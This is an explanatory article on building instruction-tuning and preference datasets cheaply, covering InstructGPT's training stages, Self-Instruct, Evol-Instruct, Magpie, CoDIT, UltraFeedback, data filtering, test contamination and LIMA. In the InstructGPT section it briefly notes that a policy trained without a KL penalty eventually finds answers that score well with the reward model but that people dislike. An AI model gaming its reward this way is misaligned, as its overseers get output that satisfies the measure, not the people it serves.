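# Building instruction-tuning datasets and replicating aligned language models on a small budget

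## What an aligned model is and how one is trained

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. Developers first train the model to predict the next token of ordinary text, which produces a *base model*. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says Xiaomi's model was trained on 27 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code. Developers then turn the base model into a chat assistant by training it further on instructions, answers and judgments of answers. This phase is called *post-training*, a term that Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces to OpenAI and the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone can download a good base model and use a stronger model to write much of the post-training data. People who can't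 afford to train a base model can therefore still try to make an assistant, though how good it will be is an open question.

### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model continues text. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, gives the example of a base model asked for the capital of France. It may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if writing a list of questions. After tuning, the same model answers that the capital is Paris. OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), behaved similarly. Fortune (2022) reported that when a user told it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well write more requests of that kind. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said this was because GPT-3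 guessed how the words would continue on a random web page. InstructGPT, the tuned version, replied in one sentence that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, gives longer examples. Asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Asked about a piece of Python code, GPT-3 produced four options lettered A to D, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the difference, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. GPT-3 already had the ability, but users could not rely on getting it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow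 instructions* (2022) says the tuning "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do.

Ouyang and colleagues call a model "aligned" if it acts in accordance with the user's intentions, which they break down into being helpful, honest and harmless. They trained on something narrower, the preferences of about 40 contractors who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. They state explicitly that these preferences do not stand in for "human values". Most of the literature on low-budget replication also uses "aligned" in this narrower sense, for a model that answers the way a particular set of judges likes.

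### The three stages of InstructGPT

The contractors first wrote good answers, called demonstrations, to some 13,000 prompts. Here is a demonstration from Dolly, a dataset from the software company Databricks. The company's employees created all of its roughly 15,000 records, according to the Indian data portal AIKosh.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Which is a species of fish? Tope or Rope |
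| Context | (empty) |
| Response | Tope |
| Category | classification |

Before training, software wraps each record in a *chat template*, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. Then comes instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It uses the same loss as the training of the base model, except that only the answer counts. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) it amounts to

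$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j \in A} \ln p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$$

where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_1$ to $t_{j-1}$ are all the tokens before it, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $A$ is the set of positions that the answer takes up. Suppose that "Tope" takes up two tokens and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9. The loss is then $-\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.9$, or about 1.71. Training nudges the parameters so that the right tokens become more probable, and once the first has reached 0.8 the loss is down to about 0.33. The marker that closes the answer normally counts too, which is how the model learns to stop.

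It is easy to forget to leave the user's words out of the loss, and the model then also learns to write the user's questions. The post *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data* calls this by far the most common mistake its author sees in empirical alignment research. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) questions the all-or-nothing rule, arguing that a model which learns nothing from prompts may struggle with new ones. It proposes separate weights for prompt and answer tokens, which the usual loss sets to zero and one.

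A base model can become an assistant quickly. In an exercise in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, the reader trains a base model of about one billion parameters on Hugging Face's *No Robots*, a set of 10,000 human-written instructions and answers. The model rambles and repeats the prompt at first, but after a few hundred training steps it gives short answers and then stops.

For the second stage, OpenAI's contractors ranked answers where before they had written them. Each contractor saw between four and nine model answers to one prompt and put them in order. Nine answers give 36 pairs, so ranking is a fast way to collect comparisons. From rankings on 33,000 prompts the team fitted a *reward model*, a network of six billion parameters that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r_\theta(x,y)$. For a prompt with $K$ ranked answers, the loss is

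$$-\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers to that prompt, $r_w$ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred, $r_l$ the score of the other one and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of one point between two answers means that the reward model puts the chance of a human preferring the higher one at 73%. The fitted model predicted the choices of the labelers it had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers it had never seen 69.6% of the time. That sounds poor until one sees that the training labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

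The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model, now called the *policy*, writes an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named PPO makes highly scored answers more likely. No human judges these answers; the stage needed only 31,000 prompts. The quantity to maximize was

$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{RL}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}_\phi(x)\right]$$

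$\pi^{RL}_\phi$ is the policy, and the first average runs over its own answers. $\pi^{SFT}$ is the model after the first stage. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over the policy's answers, is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If the policy has become a hundred times more likely than the SFT model to give some answer, that answer loses about 4.6β points of reward. This penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy trained without the penalty will eventually find answers that score well but that people dislike. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes much of the research on this stage as the question of how to spend a "KL budget". The term with γ mixes in some of the original next-token training, because the team had found that reinforcement learning alone made the model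 worse at several standard tests.

The results made the method famous. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. The training also took little compute. The first stage used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) and the last used 60, together under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself.

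The human labor was harder to get. The kind of data also mattered more than the amount. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two compilations of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the one tuned on 13,000 demonstrations. This is encouraging for anyone on a small budget, provided they can find 13,000 good demonstrations without hiring 40 people.

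### Teachers, students and where the data comes from

The usual way to avoid hiring people is to have a stronger model write the answers. In this process, called *distillation*, a *student* model learns from the outputs of a *teacher* model. Sometimes the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Builders who can access the teacher only through a paid interface often have only its text to train on, as with Alpaca, the best-known cheap replication of 2023.

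The distinction between offline and online training is easy to confuse with the one between off-policy and on-policy data. *Offline* training uses a fixed dataset collected before training begins. In *online* training, the current policy produces new answers throughout training, and a person, a reward model or a program judges them. Data is *on-policy* if it comes from the model being trained, and *off-policy* if it comes from anywhere else, such as a human, a teacher model or an older version of the same model. Suppose a team samples 10,000 answers from its own model, has them ranked and then trains on the stored rankings. The training is offline, and the data is on-policy at the first step but becomes more off-policy with each update. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from ranked pairs without a separate reward model, is often run this way.

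The difference matters because a student trained only on its teacher's text never learns to recover from its own mistakes. In use, it continues from its own output, which can lead it into situations the training data never covered. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, call this *exposure bias* and count classical distillation, which uses a fixed set of teacher answers, among the off-policy methods that suffer from it. Whether the problem is serious enough to justify the extra cost of online training is an empirical question.

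### What "replication" can mean

A team that says it has replicated an assistant may have matched its manner, its benchmark scores, or its safety behavior. Matching its manner means that judges who compare answers side by side like both about equally. Benchmarks score answers against a key. Safety behavior covers what the model refuses, how often it makes things up, and how it responds to requests for abuse. Ouyang and colleagues measured all three for InstructGPT and found that improving one did not always improve the others. Before they added the γ term, preference ratings rose while scores on reading comprehension and French translation fell. The 1.3-billion-parameter model that labelers rated highly was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt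 told it to be respectful, no fewer without that instruction, and far more when the prompt asked for toxicity.

A good result on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence about the others, even for the original model. A model's manner of responding is probably the easiest to copy, since every line of a few thousand training examples shows it. A benchmark score in mathematics or coding depends much more on what the base model has already learned.

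### How the standard recipe changed, 2022 to 2026

The standard recipe has also changed. In 2022 and 2023 developers followed InstructGPT, using demonstrations, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. By 2024 they were adding stages and far more data. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 went through six rounds of sampling, filtering and DPO. The openly documented Tülu 3 used about a million mostly synthetic instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the answer and no reward model is needed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made that last step the center of the recipe for its reasoning model R1, which it trained on checkable problems at large scale until scores stopped rising. In January 2026 Xiaomi built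 MiMo-V2-Flash by training separate specialists with reinforcement learning, in areas including mathematics, coding, search and safety, and merging them into one student by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the specialists grade every token. DeepSeek and NVIDIA have since done the same with more than ten specialists each. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger of twelve, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) a merger of two, one for agentic tasks and one for "alignment". Microsoft instead merged the specialists for MAI-Thinking-1 by ordinary fine-tuning on their answers.

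The trend is mostly bad for small budgets. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while the training of base models fell from 67% to 7%. These shares are not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 2%, which left out the computing used to serve users, but post-training's share has clearly grown. Lambert thinks that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming unattainable for those without large resources. A few hundred dollars can pay for an imitation of mainly the early part of the recipe, which is instruction tuning and perhaps a round of preference training.

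The evidence on how well that works varies widely in kind and quality. Papers that introduce a method for generating data show that it worked at least once, for people with a stake in its success. Controlled experiments, which vary one part of a recipe and hold the rest fixed, can show which part made the difference, though usually only for small models. Mathematical derivations show when offline and online training must agree, under assumptions that real training may not meet. Replications with published costs show how much the builder spent and how the resulting model did on tests the builder chose. Tests by outsiders are the best check on that choice, because outsiders can try prompts the builder never thought of. Developers' own reports cover things nobody else can see, such as who is copying their models, so they are hard to verify.

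## Published methods for generating instruction data

A base model may respond to a request by writing more requests. This makes it a poor assistant but able to write long lists of instructions, an ability that Self-Instruct, a method from December 2022, relies on. Later methods get instructions from other sources, produce answers more carefully, or discard more of the model's output.

### Self-Instruct

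*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) starts with a pool of 175 *seed* tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote by hand. Each seed has an instruction and one worked example. One instruction reads "Given the name of an exercise, explain how to do it."

To get new instructions, a program draws eight old ones from the pool, six by humans and two that the model wrote in earlier rounds. Suppose the exercise seed is among the six. The program numbers the eight under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks:", adds the label "Task 9:" and sends the text to GPT-3, which continues the list. The program cuts it off at the sixteenth task, so a single request can yield seven new instructions. One that GPT-3 wrote was "Describe your favorite video game using only verbs." (Its pairing with the exercise seed is only an illustration.)

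The program then uses GPT-3 to determine whether the new task is a classification task, meaning one with a small, fixed set of possible answers. For most tasks, GPT-3 writes an input first and then the answer. In this example, the input was the game *The Legend of Zelda* and the answer was "Explore, fight, solve, upgrade, repeat". Writing the input first produces unbalanced data for classification tasks. For example, when the task was to spot grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences that had none. GPT-3 therefore writes the answer first for classification tasks, and then an input to match it.

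Next comes the similarity filter. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, in the same order but with gaps allowed. The usual formula is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

where LCS is the length of that common sequence and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the two texts in words. The video game instruction has no word in common with the exercise seed and scores 0. An instruction such as "Given the name of a stretch, explain how to do it" would have nine of its eleven words in common with the seed, score 18/22 or 0.82, and drop out. "Describe how to perform a named workout move" asks for much the same thing but scores only 0.21, so it would pass. The filter catches repeated wording and misses repeated ideas.

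Simpler rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, instructions that are too short or too long, and answers that just repeat the input. The remaining tasks go back into the pool, so the video game task can now appear in a later prompt as one of the two machine-written examples.

Wang and colleagues generated 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples for about $600 in OpenAI fees. One of them checked a random sample of 200. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the answer was acceptable in only 58%, and every part of the record was sound in 54%. The 54% figure may be too high, because the examples they list as fully valid include a guide to tying shoelaces by wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the end.

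Training GPT-3 on this material still raised its score on 119 unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT scored 40.8. The score is again ROUGE-L, here measuring the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. Part of the gain came from the tuned model stopping when it had finished, whereas the original tended to ramble. On 252 new tasks closer to everyday use, the tuned model gave acceptable answers about 5% less often than InstructGPT. Two of the researchers graded these answers without seeing the models' names.

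In the main Self-Instruct experiment, GPT-3 wrote the instruction data and was then trained on it, with no stronger model involved. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the method as proof that a small open model can learn from a stronger proprietary one, which better describes its successors. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues had a stronger model, a newer InstructGPT, rewrite all the answers, and the model trained on them did 10% better.

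*REFINE-AF* (2025) applied a variant of the method to open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, using the same 175 seed tasks, and took about 20 days to generate 15,000 instructions.

### Rewriting instructions to make them harder

Self-Instruct does not control difficulty, and much of what it produces is easy. Evol-Instruct, the method that *WizardLM* (2023) introduced, has a chat model rewrite existing instructions. For each instruction, a program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random. Five of them make the task harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more specific, demanding more steps of reasoning, or adding complicated input such as a table or code. The sixth asks for a new and rarer task in the same field. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) reproduces the prompts, which are very plain. The main instruction in the prompt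 for making a task more specific is "Please replace general concepts with more specific concepts."

The exercise seed might come back as a request to explain an exercise to someone with a bad knee. Each rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, because a set full of extremely complex instructions would make the trained model worse at ordinary ones. The same chat model then answers the new instruction, and the program checks for four kinds of failure:

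- ChatGPT judges that the rewrite adds nothing to the original.
- The answer contains "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words, which suggests that the model could not cope.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and filler words.
- The rewrite has copied phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

If a rewrite fails, the old instruction goes back into the pool to be tried again in the next round. Four rounds turned Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, which came from Self-Instruct, into 250,000, using 624,000 requests to ChatGPT.

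To test the data, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 of the examples to produce WizardLM. They compared it with Vicuna, the same base model trained on about 70,000 real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Ten annotators compared the answers without knowing which model had produced them. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on a test the WizardLM team had assembled to include many hard tasks, and 3.8 points higher on the test that came with Vicuna.

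Both numbers are accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would think the method three times as good. A method paper can show that a procedure runs, what it costs, and that a model trained on the output beat certain rivals on certain tests. It cannot show how much of the lead depends on the choice of tests, or whether the method would still win if someone prepared the rival's data as carefully.

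Another weakness is that people have to write the rewriting rules, and rules written for one kind of task often don't suit another. Asking for a program that uses less memory makes a coding task harder but makes no sense in a chat about holidays. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) has the model write the rules as well. The model lists ways to make the given instruction more complex, makes a plan, carries it out and then reviews the result for anything unreasonable.

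### Letting a chat model write the user's turn

Both methods need a starting set of instructions, and new instructions tend to resemble it. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses no starting set. It generates instructions with Llama 3 Instruct, a chat model from Meta whose weights are public. The model's chat template has a marker that opens the user's turn, and *Magpie* sends the model that marker with nothing after it. The model writes a user's question because one normally follows the marker. *Magpie* then puts the question in the complete template and has the same model answer it.

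It is a little surprising that this works, because developers usually leave the user's words out of the loss, so the model should never have learned to write them. Xu and colleagues suspect that it keeps some implicit memory of the instructions in its training data, but they leave the question open. The method is also easy to steer with a system prompt. Describing the model as a mathematics tutor produces questions about mathematics, and describing it as an assistant for Chinese speakers produces questions in Chinese. Adding a second user marker after the first answer produces a follow-up question. *Instruction Mining From Images* (2026) extends the method to images. The model is given only an image and generates a question about it.

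This method uses no paid API, so the only cost is computing time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama generated three million examples in 206 GPU-hours, at about $0.12 per thousand examples. The 70-billion-parameter version generated one million in 614 GPU-hours, at about $1.10 per thousand. Self-Instruct cost around $7 per thousand.

Xu and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on their data and on several public datasets. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo judges the model's answers better than its own, corrected for length. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

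| Data used for instruction tuning | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5% | 42.9% |
| UltraChat (synthetic dialogues) | 208,000 | 8.3% | 50.6% |
| WildChat (real users' chats) | 652,000 | 14.6% | 48.8% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 (a mixture) | 1 million | 12.9% | 67.0% |
| Magpie, 70B teacher, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1% | 47.9% |
| Meta's own post-training | over 10 million | 22.9% | 71.7% |

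The AlpacaEval judge slightly preferred the Magpie model to Meta's own chat model, but the Magpie model trailed by 24 points in mathematics. More than half of the generated instructions were requests for information, and few required calculations. Adding 150,000 examples of mathematics, code and reasoning raised the GSM8K score to 63.1%, so much of the gap came from the mixture of topics in the training data. The high AlpacaEval score also reflects the quality of the teacher, a well-trained chat model about nine times the size of the student.

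### Starting from documents

When a model invents both the question and the answer, nothing ensures that the answer is accurate. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that generated data tends to carry over the model's errors. Later pipelines try to prevent this by starting from real documents.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, used web text as answers and generated instructions to match. They first trained LLaMA on 3,200 human-written examples to predict the instruction from the answer. This backward model then wrote an instruction for each of 502,000 passages from web pages. For a passage on pruning roses, it might write "Explain how to prune a rose bush".

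Many of the pairs were poor because most web pages don't read like answers. A second model, trained on the 3,200 examples in the normal direction, rated every pair on a five-point scale. The researchers trained a better model on the top pairs, used it to rate all the pairs again, and trained the final model on the second selection. A cutoff of 4.5 left 41,821 pairs, about one in twelve.

Training on more pairs made a model better at following instructions only when the pairs had been selected for quality in this way. The largest first-generation LLaMA (65 billion parameters), trained on the selected pairs, beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 84% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Guanaco, the same base model trained on 9,000 human-written examples, won 72%. Vicuna won 89% with half as many parameters, but it was trained on ChatGPT's answers, whereas Li and colleagues deliberately avoided training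 on a stronger model's output.

For *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) collected about 21.5 million real people's queries from chat logs, search engines and forums, and turned them into some 18 million templates. A template is a query with the specifics removed, such as a request for free apps that convert one file format to another, with both formats left blank. A small model with one billion parameters wrote the templates, after training on about 50,000 examples produced by a larger model.

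Each template comes with a description of the kind of document that could answer it. An embedding model turns the descriptions and documents into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts on similar subjects, and a search uses these to find suitable templates for each document. The researchers retrieved six templates per document, one based on the whole text and five on successive parts of it, so that the questions wouldn't all concern the opening paragraph. A model with three billion parameters then filled in the blanks and picked out the answer.

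At least 80% of each answer had to come word for word from the source document. This reduced fabrication and saved money, because the model wrote only the first and last few words of each copied passage, with a mark for the gap, and an ordinary program filled in the rest. A judge model then scored each pair from 1 to 5, and pairs below 4 were discarded.

Patel and colleagues generated more than a billion question-and-answer pairs from existing documents, enough to replace the ordinary text on which a base model trains. They trained models of 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, some on the original documents and some on the same number of tokens of question-and-answer pairs. With about 300 billion tokens, the model trained on documents scored 24.0% on MixEval, a blend of knowledge tests, and the model trained on the new pairs scored 33.0%. A model trained on an earlier set of questions and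 answers from the same documents scored 27.1%. The comparison with plain documents somewhat favors the new pairs because their format matches the test's. The lead over the earlier question-and-answer set is harder to attribute to format. People on a small budget are unlikely to repeat the experiment, but they can download the pairs.

A document pipeline can also produce questions that are all alike. *EmbGen* (Lenin and Nicastro, 2026) splits a company's or profession's documents into named things and their descriptions, then recombines these across documents before generating questions, so that some answers draw on more than one source.

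### Data for a single field

Suitable documents are often confidential or expensive, and writing good seeds requires an expert. In *DS²-Instruct*, Xu, Samia and Liu (2026) try to generate training data for a specialized field from only a task description. The model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct first lists 50 keywords. Then, in each of 100 rounds, it takes a few random keywords and adds five prerequisite concepts and five concepts that build on those keywords. A search of public texts such as Wikipedia and scientific papers adds terms the model missed.

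The program combines each keyword with each of the six levels of thinking in Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme teachers use when writing exams. The levels are remembering, understanding, applying, analyzing, evaluating and creating. For example, "compound interest" might produce a request for a definition at the remembering level and a savings problem at the applying level. Other instructions combine two keywords.

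The model then answers every instruction $N$ times, and the program counts how often each final answer comes up:

$$V(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\text{ans}(y_m) = \text{ans}(y)\big)$$

Here $\text{ans}(y)$ is the final answer in response $y$, and the term in the sum is 1 when two final answers agree and 0 otherwise. If seven of ten attempts at the savings problem end in $1,102.50, that answer has a vote of 0.7. If the vote for the most common answer falls below a set threshold, the method discards the instruction as unclear or too hard. Otherwise it adds the most common answer to the dataset.

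With 6,000 examples per field, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from an average of 48.9% to 55.0% on seven tests in finance, medicine, science, logic and mathematics. A version of Self-Instruct with seeds from the same fields raised its average to 51.7%. The other two models gained much more: Llama 3 went from 14.3% to 42.8% and Mistral from 9.7% to 37.8%.

Those starting scores are suspiciously low, however. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, Llama scored 12.5% before training, half of what guessing would give, and 30.4% after, not far above chance. The untrained model must often have failed to answer in a form the grader accepted, and much of the improvement probably came from learning to do so. Qwen, which could already handle the format, gained almost nothing on that test.

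### Better answers to the same instructions

A majority vote costs little to run, but it fails where a model is consistently wrong. If the teacher has learned a common misconception, all ten attempts will repeat it. Some domains allow a more reliable test. *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) generates examples of requests to business software and compares each one with the software's formal specification, so a request with a missing field fails even if a model would accept it. Essays and advice have no such specification, so builders fall back on *best-of-N* sampling, in which the teacher writes several answers and a judge model picks one.

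Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, changed the way the teacher writes. A chat model's answer mixes what it learned as a base model with what post-training added, and they wanted the student to learn mainly the second part. Their method, CoDIT, runs the chat model and its own base model side by side. For each possible next token $v$ it computes

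$$s(v) = \ln P_{\text{chat}}(v) - \ln P_{\text{base}}(v)$$

and picks the token with the highest score, provided that the chat model finds it reasonably likely: $P_{\text{chat}}(v)$ must be at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability of the chat model's favorite token.

Suppose the chat model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, and the base model gives them 0.4, 0.05 and 0.00001. Their scores are about 0.2, 1.8 and 4.6. The third token has the highest score but would ruin the sentence. CoDIT excludes it because, with $\alpha$ at 0.1, its chat-model probability is below the limit of 0.05. CoDIT therefore selects the second token, whereas ordinary decoding would most likely have selected the first.

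There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change that post-training made to the base model's parameters. If that change is small, a first-order approximation gives

$$s(v) \approx \Delta\theta^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \ln P_{\text{base}}(v)$$

The right-hand side measures how fast the probability of $v$ would grow if the base model's parameters moved in the same direction as they did in post-training. Choosing high-scoring tokens therefore encodes that direction in the text, and a student of any size or design can learn from it. Ichinose and colleagues checked this by training a teacher's own base model on the answers and comparing the resulting parameter change with $\Delta\theta$. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) was 0.149 with CoDIT and 0.132 with ordinary answers, a small difference in the predicted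 direction.

The main experiment used 250,333 questions from real users and paired each of three teacher models with each of three student models. In all nine pairings, the student scored higher on WildBench, a test made of real users' requests, after training on CoDIT's answers than after training on the teacher's ordinary ones. The average score was 45.3 with ordinary answers, 46.6 with the best of five ordinary answers, and 48.9 with CoDIT. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, CoDIT came first in four of the nine pairings.

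These comparisons hold the teacher, the questions and the student fixed, so they isolate the effect of the decoding, unlike the comparison with other people's datasets. An 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 54.1 on WildBench after training on CoDIT's answers from Google's Gemma 3, and 26.9 after training on Magpie's data. But training on ordinary answers from the same Gemma model to the same questions already gave 48.3, so about four-fifths of the lead over Magpie comes from a newer teacher and different questions, not from contrastive decoding. Tables that rank whole datasets are common in method papers, and most of them lack the scores needed to separate these effects.

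### Preference pairs labelled by a model

OpenAI had paid contractors to rank answers for InstructGPT. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used GPT-4 instead. The dataset has 63,967 prompts from six sources, according to *AIR* (2025). *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes how four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt, producing about 256,000 answers in total. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models, so the answers differ widely in quality.

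GPT-4 rated every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and added written comments. It received all four answers at once, which makes it easier to apply the same standard to each. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that, in the version many people train on, each pair consists of the answer with the highest overall score, labeled "chosen", and a random pick from the other three, labeled "rejected". If the four answers score 9, 8, 6 and 3, the pair may be 9 against 3, where the difference is obvious, or 9 against 8, where it may be noise.

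To build preference pairs, Magpie uses a single model to answer each question five times. A reward model scores the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form the pair. Because both come from the same model, the student can't simply learn to prefer one model's style to another's.

UltraFeedback's labels are cheap, but they record only GPT-4's judgment. GPT-4 can rate a false answer as truthful because it makes the same error as the model that wrote it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs raised a model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.2 points, its TruthfulQA score by 3.9 and its GSM8K score by 3.7. The model's score did not change on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers obey precise instructions such as a word limit. As with Magpie, the biggest gain came on a test judged by another model.

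### Filters, duplicates and test questions

All of these pipelines produce a lot of bad data, and the filters have become more elaborate than the steps that generate the data. SeRL (2025) still uses Self-Instruct's ROUGE-L threshold and list of forbidden words. To filter by difficulty, it also has the model answer each question several times and drops questions on which nearly all or very few of the answers agree. DS²-Instruct keeps the questions with near-total agreement. SeRL drops them because it uses its questions for reinforcement learning, where the model learns little from a question it always answers the same way. DS²-Instruct keeps them because its data is for instruction tuning, where agreement is a sign that the stored answer is right.

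Filters that rely on a model's judgment are now also used on the text for base models. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic comparison in which this kind of filtering mattered more than anything else in assembling a good training set. However, a model used as a judge may approve its own mistakes. *Mimir* (2026), on a small model for Danish and English, describes pipelines in which one model, Gemma 4 31B, both writes the examples and audits them. The audit is a separate request with its own criteria, but a gap in Gemma's Danish would affect both the writing and the audit. Mimir's builders also repair flawed answers in existing datasets instead of deleting them, which makes sense for a language with little data.

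Xu and colleagues compared the embeddings of Magpie's instructions to find duplicates that differ in wording. An embedding represents each instruction as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and they measured the distance from each point to its nearest neighbor. Two requests to explain an exercise would count as neighbors even if they shared hardly any words, a case that ROUGE-L misses.

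Test questions in the training data are a more serious problem, because they make a dataset look better than it is. Ichinose and colleagues took their questions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of a million conversations, and found that it contained 24% of AlpacaEval's prompts and 33% of MT-Bench's word for word. With near-matches included, the shares rose to 39% and 51%. Apparently, people often paste test questions into chatbots when trying them out.

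The usual way to remove test questions from a dataset is to search for *n-grams*, sequences of $n$ words or characters, that it shares with the tests. Patel and colleagues used this method to remove queries and finished pairs that matched common tests. Ichinose and colleagues removed every question with at least 80% overlap in sequences of 13 characters, cut each dataset to 80,000 examples and retrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama. With CoDIT's answers from Gemma as training data, the model's WildBench score fell from 54.1 to 52.1, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 52.7% to 47.3%. Some of that drop may come from the smaller dataset. CoDIT's data still beat the rival datasets, so the overlap did not determine the ranking. An n-gram search can miss reworded test questions, and no search of the dataset can show whether the teacher's own training data included the test.

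## Controlled experiments on instruction data

Researchers who keep the student model fixed and vary only the data have argued most about how much of it a student needs.

### One thousand curated examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known case for small datasets. According to the paper's *superficial alignment hypothesis*, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities before post-training, which only teaches it what format and style to use with people. If that is right, a few good examples should be enough for post-training.

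Zhou and colleagues trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took the last 50 from an academic collection of language tasks. The questions covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. To keep the style consistent, they filtered out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person.

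On 300 test prompts, crowd workers found LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. Those two models differ from LIMA in almost everything, so a comparison with Alpaca's data is more informative. The team trained the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and the workers tended to prefer LIMA. The test probably favored LIMA a little, because team members wrote 230 of the 300 prompts, and they acknowledge that the writers of the test prompts had been in contact with the writers of the training prompts.

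Smaller experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tested the effects of quality, diversity and quantity separately. ChatGPT graded each model's answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. With 2,000 training examples each, a model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than one trained on unfiltered answers. It also scored higher than a model trained on wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange answers did not raise the score.

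LIMA's training data initially had no dialogues, and 15 of the model's 42 replies in ten test conversations failed. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained the model, only 1 of 46 replies failed. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model to converse from nothing, so it must already have had most of that ability.

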